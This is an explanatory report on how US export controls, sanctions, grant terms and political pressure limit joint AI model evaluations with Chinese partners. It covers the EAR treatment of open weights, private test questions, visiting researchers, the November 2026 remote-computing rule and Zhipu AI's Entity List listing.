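# US legal and political limits on AI evaluation with Chinese partners

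## American AI evaluators, their Chinese counterparts and the rules between them

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold or what risks it carries. American and Chinese organisations run such tests on the same Chinese models. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can download, run and alter them. People in both countries have proposed that the two sides do some of this testing together, but American law and politics limit how far they can go.

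American rules can limit how American and Chinese evaluators work together even when the model they test is public. The weights are seldom the problem, since anyone can get them without asking the developer. But the evaluators also share other things, such as unpublished test questions, code, early findings, time on each other's computers and sometimes money, and American rules can apply to any of these. Some rules also depend on who the partner is, almost regardless of what is shared.

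Open weights make it much simpler to test a model without going through its developer, because an evaluator can run the model elsewhere. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to use an interface that the developer controls. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing developer Zhipu AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, without using either company's own service. Its test questions therefore did not have to pass through the developers.

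### Four acts of evaluation work

"Working with the Chinese on evaluation" can mean four quite different things, and most confusion about what is legal comes from running them together.

An evaluator can test a public Chinese model without a Chinese partner. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI had assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* records.

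Evaluators can also compare published results without being in contact. For example, the American and British governments both tested GLM-5.2's ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST rated it level with Opus 4.6, a closed American model from February 2026. UK AISI found the same on short tasks that each require one specific skill, but on long simulated attacks GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. Readers would need the test material itself to work out how much of the difference between the two reports comes from the model and how much from the tests.

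Hence the wish to exchange unpublished prompts, code or findings. Evaluators keep their best questions back for a good reason: a model may have met a published question in training, in which case a right answer proves little. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives a current example. Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, worked with CAISI on a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, which covers requests that could serve either an ordinary or a harmful purpose. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told the outlet that the data had to be held out, so that no model had seen it before. An evaluator who sends a set like that to a colleague in Shanghai is transferring something that is not public, even if the model it will be used on is. (Published information mostly falls outside the export rules. Unpublished material gets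 no such automatic pass, and handing controlled technology to a Chinese national inside the United States can count as an export too.)

The last of the four is a full joint evaluation, in which both sides run one test together using shared machines or money. NIST lists a joint exercise between CAISI and the British institute, so the format exists between governments. A joint evaluation with a Chinese partner would involve everything in an exchange of unpublished material. The two sides might also sign a contract, or one might give the other access to its computing hardware or pay the other's staff.

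These boundaries are easy to cross by accident. In July 2026, Chinese evaluators held a closed-door workshop on testing methods in Shanghai, and members of a US delegation were among the more than 70 participants, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). At such an event, a speaker who follows a slide of published scores with one of unreleased test questions has gone from comparing results to exchanging unpublished material, probably without noticing.

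### The American evaluators

CAISI is the official tester, and its position in late 2026 is shaky. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the older name is still more familiar. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes an office with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre also had no statute of its own in June, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

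The centre still publishes some work. The chemistry test with Scale came out in October, and that month the centre also joined the National Security Agency and others in issuing advice on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

American evaluators outside government include universities, non-profits and companies, many of which have some tie to the state. Carnegie Mellon University won $6 million from NIST in 2024 for a centre on testing AI systems. METR, a non-profit in California, is known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own. OpenMined, another non-profit, has signed a research agreement with CAISI, according to NIST, and the company Scale works under the same type of agreement. These ties matter because many of the American rules apply only to organisations that take government money or do government work.

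### The Chinese evaluators

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives its full Chinese name, which describes it, more accurately, as a research network. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance lists eight founders: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two state institutes for technology policy and testing, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

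The association was still active in July 2026, when it organised the Shanghai workshop. It presents itself as China's representative in dealings with foreign safety institutes, but how much it can do in that role is less clear. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expected it to face substantial domestic challenges and growing geopolitical tension. DigiChina noted that China had been outside the international network of such institutes from the start, and that China's role in their joint tests was uncertain.

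So an American who wants a technical partner would more likely talk to one of the members, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is the obvious candidate. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, calls it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a testing framework with hundreds of benchmarks for Chinese and foreign models. It also trains its own large models, takes state support and does commercial work. There is little public evidence that it can require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. This mixture is awkward for an American lawyer because the same partner may be an evaluator, a developer and a state-backed institution.

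The Beijing bodies are easy to confuse. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is the research institute among the association's founders. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a separate group led by the scientist Zeng Yi, and its testing project, ForesightSafety Bench, covers catastrophic risks among others. Concordia AI, also in Beijing, is a social enterprise that works on AI safety and on contact between Chinese and foreign researchers. It is not one of the eight founders. Industry has its own testing forum, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which had 1,439 member organisations in 2026 and developed several testing frameworks in 2025, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

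In his part of the Shanghai account, Graylin reported that Chinese regulators still think of safety mainly as control over information, and that proposals about AI escaping human control would get little support from them. He thought work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. He may well be right about the diplomacy, but this focus would steer joint testing towards subjects where evaluators have the most reason to keep their test questions secret, and where a shared test is harder to clear with a lawyer than one in arithmetic.

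### Five sources of limits

American limits on this work come from five places.

- Export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces, restrict what Americans may send abroad or release to foreign nationals at home, and are stricter for the foreign organisations on the bureau's Entity List, Zhipu AI among them. They can bind every kind of evaluator, including a small non-profit that has never dealt with the government.
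- Financial sanctions, which the Treasury Department runs, forbid almost all dealings with anyone on a separate register called the SDN List. They reach private organisations and individuals as well.
- Research-funding conditions are terms that a funder attaches to its grants, and they can restrict whom the grant holder works with. They bind whoever takes the money, most often a university.
- Bans on government systems keep named products off official devices and networks, and often out of official purchasing. They bind agencies, contractors where the ban extends to them, and public universities where a state government has passed its own.
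- Political pressure comes from investigations, hearings, public letters and bills that have not passed. It binds nobody, though an evaluator that lives on public money will feel it more than one with private donors.

The same joint test can therefore raise different legal problems for each potential American participant. A non-profit funded by private donations has to check the export rules and the sanctions list, and if neither bars the test, none of the other restrictions above applies to it. A professor at a state university has to check those too, then the terms of every grant that funds the work, then whether the state allows the model on university computers. A company with federal contracts has to check the terms of those contracts. CAISI's staff also can't start a project with a foreign institution unless the administration wants one.

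### Prohibition and caution

A legal prohibition has a text, an authority that enforces it and a definable set of people who must obey it. An organisation acts out of caution when it avoids something that no such text forbids it to do. From outside the two look the same, because in both cases the test doesn't take place. One way to tell them apart is to ask who could penalise that particular evaluator, and under which rule. If nobody can answer, the evaluator is probably acting out of caution.

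In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the article cites a notice from the US Department of Energy. It also reports that Microsoft had already made a DeepSeek model available to its commercial customers. The order legally binds the agencies, but a private evaluator that deletes its own copy of DeepSeek in response does so by choice.

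Avoiding a Chinese partner out of caution can be sensible. Sometimes the law is unclear, and a legal opinion would cost more than a small test is worth. In other cases the law is clear enough, but the evaluator worries about how people will react. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on tests by the developers themselves or by outside firms that the developers pick. If that is even roughly true, an American evaluator depends on the goodwill of American developers and might turn down a Chinese partner just to keep it, even if no rule required this. Projects that no one proposed leave no record, so the evidence on caution is bound to be thinner than the evidence on law.

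Bills add to the confusion because people often talk about them as if they were in force. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes one from October 2026, under which NIST would work with the AI industry on standards for protecting models. The bill's definition of that industry excludes companies headquartered in China. The bill had only gone to committee and does not change what NIST may do now, but a NIST official planning a meeting with Chinese firms would surely take note of it.

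NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks, which include assessing the systems of "adversaries" and looking for hidden backdoors in them. Nothing in the list rules out joint tests with foreign institutes, and CAISI has run one with the British. Working with Britain but only studying China looks more like policy than law, and policy can change faster. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

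## A joint test of an open-weight model under US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including items with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules affect the daily work of a joint evaluation because an email, a video call or a shared folder can count as an export. Most of what evaluators exchange either falls outside the EAR or can go to China without a licence. The exceptions are mostly in cyber and biological misuse, which are among the subjects evaluators most want to test.

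An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the rules cover it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 734*, this includes everything located in the United States and everything of American origin anywhere in the world, unless an exclusion applies. If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter then classifies it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99. Finally, the exporter determines whether the transfer needs a licence, which depends on the item's classification, the destination, the recipient and the use.

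An item that is "subject to the EAR" does not necessarily need a licence, though many people stop after the first step and assume it does. An EAR99 item can normally go to a civilian recipient in China without one.

### A constructed example

This example uses two fictional organisations. A non-profit in California, funded by private donors, and a civilian research institute in Shanghai want to know how much a Chinese open-weight model would help someone planning a cyberattack or a misuse of biology. The institute is not on the Entity List or any other US list, no listed organisation owns a share of it, and the non-profit has no reason to think it works for the Chinese armed forces.

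Both sides download the same weights. They run a public benchmark and then 300 private questions, 150 on each subject, which the Americans wrote with outside experts and do not plan to publish. The Americans also write the test code. A researcher from Shanghai spends two months in California. The partners rent computing power, then publish a paper under both names.

| What moves | Subject to the EAR? | Likely classification | Licence for China? |
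| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, as released | No | None needed | No |
| Public benchmark | No | None needed | No |
| Private question set | Only the parts that count as unpublished "technology" | EAR99, unless a passage holds controlled technology | Usually not; yes for most controlled technology |
| Test code | Yes, unless the partners mean to publish it | EAR99, with exceptions for encryption and hacking tools | Usually not |
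| Logs | Same as the questions and answers in them | Same as the questions and answers | Usually not |
| Draft paper | No, if all of it is meant for publication | None needed | No |
| Visiting researcher | Depends on what the visitor sees | Same as the material | Generally as if the material went to China |
| Cloud computing | The chips are; renting out their capacity traditionally was not | ECCN 3A090 or 4A090 for advanced chips and servers | None for the evaluators at this scale |

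### Weights and benchmarks that anyone can download

Under 15 CFR 734.7, unclassified software or technology counts as published, and so falls outside the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. The nationality of the developer or recipient makes no difference. The Shanghai institute would presumably download the weights itself, but the Americans could also send it a copy. The public benchmark also counts as published.

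Material that is easy to get may still not count as published because of the condition about restrictions. This may apply to a benchmark whose creators approve each user by hand, or to a set of weights under a licence that forbids passing on copies.

Evaluators also often alter a model before testing it. They may train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, to see what an attacker with the same weights could do. The altered copy is a new, unpublished item, so the original's status does not carry over to it. No ECCN currently names model weights, so the copy would most likely be EAR99 and could go to Shanghai without a licence, though sending anyone a model without its safeguards may still be unwise.

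### The private questions

The partners want to keep the 300 questions unpublished, but being unpublished does not by itself make the questions subject to the EAR. Under a note to section 734.3, the rules cover information only if it is "technology", which means roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce, operate or maintain an item. Neither a multiple-choice question about the history of a computer worm nor a test score is technology in this sense. An answer key that explains step by step how to make something probably is.

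The Americans therefore have to sort the question set before they share it. Most questions in a typical test concern facts from textbooks and papers, which still count as published when they appear in a private question. But if the outside experts have written down unpublished practical know-how, such as why a procedure tends to fail and how to correct it, that passage may be "technology" under the export rules. If it also concerns something on the Commerce Control List, it may be controlled technology, which can need a licence. A good misuse test is likely to contain some of this know-how, because questions drawn entirely from the literature can't show whether a model goes beyond it. DualChem, the private chemistry question set that Scale AI built with CAISI, is the kind of material that would need this sorting before anyone sent it to China.

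If the non-profit is unsure about an item, it can ask BIS under section 734.6 to classify it or to give an advisory opinion. That takes time, so a small team might reasonably drop the doubtful questions instead.

### Test code and logs

The Americans' code sends each question to the model, records the reply and scores it. While unpublished, the code is generally subject to the EAR, but it is very unlikely to be on the Commerce Control List. The list sorts software by function and covers such things as encryption, tools for breaking into computers, and programs for designing or making controlled goods. The test code has none of these functions, so it is EAR99, and the Americans can email it to Shanghai without a licence even if they never publish it.

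Code with its own encryption functions can fall under ECCN 5D002. Under section 734.7(b), such software remains subject to the EAR even after it is published online, until it meets some further conditions. Code that lets a model build and launch attacks on test machines is a harder case, discussed below.

The rules can also cover code that the Chinese side wrote. Items in the United States are subject to the EAR wherever they came from, so if the Americans download an unpublished script from Shanghai, fix a bug and send it back, they have exported it. This has no practical consequence if the code is EAR99.

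The logs record prompts, replies and, in the cyber tests, the commands that the model ran. Since a log repeats the questions, it reveals the private test and needs the same sorting. The status of the replies is less clear, because section 734.7 does not address text that a public model generates in response to a private prompt. It is safer to treat the replies as unpublished, since nobody has made that particular text available to the public, although anyone with the weights could arguably get much the same answer. If an expert recognises controlled know-how in a reply, the Americans should hold that log back until they have classified it.

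Where the files are stored also matters. Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified software or technology is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard and nobody intentionally stores it in a country in Group D:5, BIS's label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Americans can therefore keep an encrypted backup in Germany without it counting as an export. They can't use the provision to share the files with their partner, because the partner has to decrypt a file to use it. Handing over a password also needs authorisation if the sender knows that it will release material that requires a licence.

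### The paper and the freedom to publish

Under section 734.7(a)(5), a manuscript, presentation, dataset or algorithm already counts as published when its author submits it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, including foreign ones, intending to make it public if it is accepted. The same applies to material that an author sends, with that intention, to researchers doing fundamental research or to the organisers of an open conference. The partners can therefore send drafts of the joint paper to and from Shanghai, along with any data that will be published with it. The rule does not cover an appendix of private questions that they plan to cut before publication. Showing slides at a closed-door meeting like the July workshop in Shanghai does not count as publishing them, because the provision on conferences requires an event that the interested public can generally attend.

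Before there is a draft, the partners can rely on section 734.8, on fundamental research. It defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software that arise from such research are outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish them. The exclusion does not cover controlled material that someone provides for the research.

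A team can lose this exclusion by giving up its freedom to publish. A donor may review the paper before publication to check that it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the donor supplied, and may delay it briefly to protect a patent. But if the donor can veto the paper for any reason, the results no longer count as intended for publication. A confidentiality agreement can also end the exclusion. For example, researchers accept a proprietary restriction if they get early access to the model's next version by agreeing to keep their findings secret until the developer approves their release.

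Government review poses less risk. Research that a team voluntarily submits to the US government for prepublication review keeps its status if the team complies with the outcome, and scientists at federal agencies can go through their agency's normal review. If the government funds the research and attaches specific security controls, the researchers must satisfy those first. These controls can bar foreign participants, which would end the joint test even if the EAR allowed it.

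Researchers most commonly lose the exclusion by deciding to restrict technology or software in their results, which makes it subject to the EAR under a note to section 734.8. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities routinely do this, with good reason, when they publish the scores and a few harmless samples and withhold the rest. Only the published part keeps the exclusion, so it makes sense to separate the two from the first day of the project.

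Losing the exclusion usually matters little. The withheld material becomes subject to the EAR and the exporter classifies it, but ordinary test code is still EAR99 and needs no licence. The loss matters when the withheld material is controlled technology, because the exclusion may have been the only thing that allowed it to be exported without a licence.

Under the EAR, an evaluator may need a licence to send a dangerous answer key privately to a single careful colleague in Shanghai, but posting the same key on an open website generally puts it outside the rules. The exclusions protect open science, but they are a poor guide to what is safe to share.

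Section 734.10 also excludes EAR99 software and technology from the EAR when someone releases them to help develop or apply a technical standard that is, or will be, public. A shared testing method might qualify if the partners wrote it up as guidelines for general use. The exclusion adds little when the partner is unlisted, because EAR99 material could go to that partner without a licence anyway. It could matter more for work involving a listed company such as Zhipu AI.

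### The visitor from Shanghai

Under 15 CFR 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule applies to the researcher who comes to California, even if nothing leaves the state. A release can happen through a conversation, a document or a look at a screen, if the look actually reveals technology or source code. Watching the model answer questions through an ordinary interface usually reveals neither. The rule also exempts object code, the compiled form of a program, so a visitor may run a program even if they could not be shown its source code.

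The relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. A Chinese citizen with an American green card is not a foreign person under the EAR, so showing them the code is not an export.

In the example, the visitor can read the public files and the EAR99 test code. Showing the visitor a private answer key that contains controlled technology would generally require the same licence as emailing it to Shanghai. The rule applies even without a foreign partner, so if the non-profit employs a Chinese citizen on a work visa to help write biology questions, it has to check whether sharing material with that employee requires a licence. An American who flies to Shanghai with the test code on a laptop has made an ordinary export.

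### Where a licence is needed

The cyber half of the question set could fall under the controls on "intrusion software". The EAR define this roughly as software made to evade or defeat a computer's defences to take or change data, or to make the machine run outside instructions. The controls cover unpublished technology for developing such software (part of ECCN 4E001) and programs specially designed to generate, deliver or command it (ECCN 4D004). A question that asks a model to explain a well-known flaw falls well outside these controls. A private, working exploit for an unknown flaw, with notes on how it was developed, may well be covered. An agent framework that helps a model write and launch new exploits is a less clear case, and its classification would depend largely on what it was designed to do.

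The export rules have carve-outs for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, so a team that finds a real flaw during a test has some room to report it. A licence exception for cybersecurity items also exists, but it is narrow for recipients in China and even narrower for government-run research institutes, which make up a good share of the likely Chinese partners.

The biological half of the test raises a similar problem. The Commerce Control List covers many pathogens and toxins, some laboratory equipment, and technology for developing or producing them. It doesn't cover general biology or anything already in the open literature. Unpublished expert guidance on producing a listed agent is the kind of information that needs a licence for China, and a licence officer would have good reason to ask why two research groups need to exchange it. The Americans could avoid the question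 by keeping test items containing such guidance in the United States, running them on their own copy of the model, and sending Shanghai only the scores.

Other material is outside the EAR only because another agency controls it. The Department of Energy regulates technology for producing special nuclear material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates exports of certain reactor equipment. The example has no nuclear questions, but if the partners added some, they would have other agencies to consult besides BIS.

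The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The rules also cover "technical data", which broadly means the information someone needs to design, make, operate, repair or modify a listed item. US policy is to refuse exports of listed items and technical data to China. An AI evaluator would most likely encounter technical data if an expert writing the questions had worked on a military programme and drew on what they learned there. Information in the public domain is not technical data. But the ITAR also control "defense services", meaning help to foreigners with military items, and an American can provide such a service using only public information.

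The EAR have a counterpart to this in Section 744.6, which controls what Americans do as well as what they send. According to Bureau of Industry and Security text from August 2026, it covers activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, and certain military-intelligence uses and users. An American who knowingly provides services to a Chinese military-intelligence body can break this rule even if the model, the benchmark and the code are all public. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a team can't protect itself by not asking who its partner works for. The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and to anyone physically in the United States, which would include the visitor from Shanghai.

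State funding does not make a civilian institute a military-intelligence user, and an ordinary military laboratory is one only if it does intelligence work. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed extending the limits on American support to military users in general, but the August 2026 text still mentions only military intelligence. A separate rule restricts exports to Chinese military users, but it applies only to the items listed in BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy*, so it does not cover published weights.

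None of this stops the constructed test as planned, as long as the Americans remove any controlled technology from what they share. But wilful violations of the export-control statute are punishable by up to 20 years in prison, which probably explains why some lawyers advise against sharing any private test material, even material that needs no licence.

### The control on closed model weights

For a time, the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It created ECCN 4E091 for the unreleased weights of certain advanced models, known as closed-weight models, and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

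The entry did not cover open-weight models. Even if BIS had enforced it strictly, it would not have applied to the hypothetical test, because the partners use a model that anyone can download. It would have mattered if an American company had wanted to give the Shanghai institute a copy of its closed model to test.

BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, but left the text in place for a year and a half. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also removed section 734.9(l), which had extended the control to weights that foreigners produced abroad using certain American-controlled computing hardware, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. An evaluator who relies on a copy of the EAR from before that date could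 easily conclude that a control on weights is still in force.

Closed weights held in the United States are unpublished, so they are still subject to the EAR and cannot be exported freely in every case. Without an ECCN of their own, they would usually be EAR99, and an American company could probably send them to an unlisted civilian institute in China without a licence. The stronger barrier is commercial, since few companies would hand over their most valuable files for a test.

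### Shared computing and the November 2026 rule

The rule that abolished the control on weights also introduced one on computing. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American AI chips, but many have rented time on them in data centres abroad, particularly in South-East Asia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new control is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

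The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it is in force while the public can still comment on it. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips and servers, or to move them or change their use abroad, when the person doing so knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a D:5 country such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

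The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", BIS's measure of the combined power of a group of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 units per chip. If the joint test runs on one server with eight H100s, that server has about 128,000 units, or around 1 per cent of the threshold.

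A small test can still count towards a larger total. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at one data centre, or across several that share their work as a single system. If the partners rented their server from a provider in Malaysia that already served many Chinese customers, BIS would add their 1 per cent to those customers' share. Whoever supplied or controlled the chips would be responsible for getting a licence. The provider would either ask the evaluators who they were or refuse to serve them.

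The Chinese partner would still count under the rule even if the American non-profit rented the server in its own name. The rule covers indirect access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It is less certain whether a Chinese research institute is a "company", the word BIS uses in its summary of the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restriction as applying to "entities". A provider with a licence at stake will probably assume that the institute counts.

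A server in the United States is a better choice. The control applies when someone exports chips, moves them abroad or changes their use within a foreign country, and none of that happens if the Shanghai team logs in to a machine in California. Older BIS guidance also helps. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS also did not consider it an export to let foreigners use software on an American server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it.

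Under this guidance, a joint evaluation could export very little. The Americans could host the private test in California and let their partner run the model against it and see the scores, but not the questions or the code.

Even a small dedicated computing cluster abroad could create a licensing risk. An older rule, section 744.23, can require a licence when someone exports advanced chips on behalf of a Chinese company. BIS's examples, quoted by WilmerHale, include a Chinese customer that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. If the partners set up a small site in Singapore and the Shanghai institute did most of the computing there, they might stay far below the new threshold but still need a licence under section 744.23. Sending advanced chips to the institute in China would directly involve the hardware controls.

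BIS's claims about past violations may make providers even more careful. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in the *National Law Review*, describes the bureau's position that renting computing to Chinese companies from third countries has been a violation since 2023, even though the 2023 rule did not expressly mention such services. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Still, a provider that might already have broken the rules, in the bureau's view, is unlikely to take on a new Chinese customer for a small research contract.

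The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The one notable exception that WilmerHale identifies is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, and it would not cover a safety test. If a joint evaluation needed more than about 750 H100s in a foreign data centre, the provider would therefore need a licence. A smaller evaluation might also require one if the provider's other Chinese customers took the total over the threshold.

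## Zhipu AI's place on the Entity List

Zhipu AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so Americans would need a licence to email it ordinary test code, and BIS would probably refuse. The Shanghai institute in the constructed example was on no US list, so the Americans could email it the same code without a licence. The listing restricts what Americans send to Zhipu AI, but it doesn't stop them from downloading and testing its GLM models.

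### The January 2025 listing

BIS added ten Zhipu AI companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) lists Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with "Zhipu AI" as an alias, and nine related companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Three of the ten, including Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology, do not have "Zhipu" in their names, and the trading name Z.ai does not appear in the rule. An evaluator who searches the rule for one familiar name can therefore miss part of the listing.

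The rule's one-sentence justification is that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It mentions no contract, project or military customer, so an outsider can't judge from the rule how strong the case against Zhipu AI is. An organisation can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The activity doesn't have to involve American goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

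Zhipu AI replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, because it already had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). It has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the listing did not stop it from building strong models.

The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Zhipu AI can apply in writing for removal, and the restrictions stay in force until the committee agrees and the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the change.

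The rule that added Zhipu AI to the Entity List also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, to make joint energy research easier. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, presented the listing as a penalty for supporting China's military and the removals as a reward for working with the United States. Better relations with Beijing could in principle lead to Zhipu AI's removal too, but any one department could block it.

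### What the listing controls

Under Zhipu AI's Entity List entry, exporters need a licence to provide it with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses them by default. The requirement covers EAR99 items as well as those on the Commerce Control List, so even a short unpublished script that scores multiple-choice answers needs a licence. For an unlisted civilian partner in China, the need for a licence depends mainly on which of those two categories the item falls into.

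| What the American side shares | Licence for the unlisted Shanghai institute? | Licence for Zhipu AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights, papers and benchmarks | No | No |
| Draft of a paper meant for publication | No | No |
| Test scores | No | No |
| Unpublished EAR99 test code | No | Yes |
| Unpublished EAR99 technology, such as some answer keys | No | Yes |
| Controlled technology | Usually | Yes |
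| Unpublished source code shown to a visiting employee | No, if EAR99 | Possibly, as a deemed export |

The "no" answers in the last column follow from the listing's scope, which adds a licence requirement only for items subject to the EAR. So an American researcher can even write a paper with Zhipu AI scientists and exchange drafts with them, provided that the authors intend to publish everything they exchange.

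A licence exception is a standing permission for a defined kind of export. According to the BIS guidance, exporters generally cannot use licence exceptions for listed organisations unless the organisation's entry names one. Zhipu AI's entry in the January 2025 rule does not name any.

Under the same guidance, American companies may deal with a listed organisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a listing does not prohibit buying from the listed party, although a buyer should check that any American goods on offer reached the seller lawfully. Nor do the EAR by themselves prohibit a bank transfer to a listed company, unless it is connected with an unlawful transaction. The export rules therefore allow an evaluator to pay Zhipu AI for access to a model.

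Talking to the company's staff is also legal, within limits. An American can discuss published results with a Zhipu AI engineer at a conference in California, but may need a licence to show the engineer unpublished source code because Zhipu AI is on the Entity List. A visitor from an unlisted Shanghai institute could read the same EAR99 code without a licence.

A licence is required if a listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end user, so sending the material through someone else doesn't avoid the restriction. An American who sends test code to an unlisted university, knowing that the university will pass it to Zhipu AI, needs a licence. A British evaluator who forwards unpublished American code to the company also needs one, because this counts as a "reexport".

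### Where institutions stop short of the law

BIS advises American companies to treat transactions "of any nature" with a listed organisation as a red flag, its term for a warning sign that an exporter should look into before going ahead. This advice does not make a lawful conversation unlawful.

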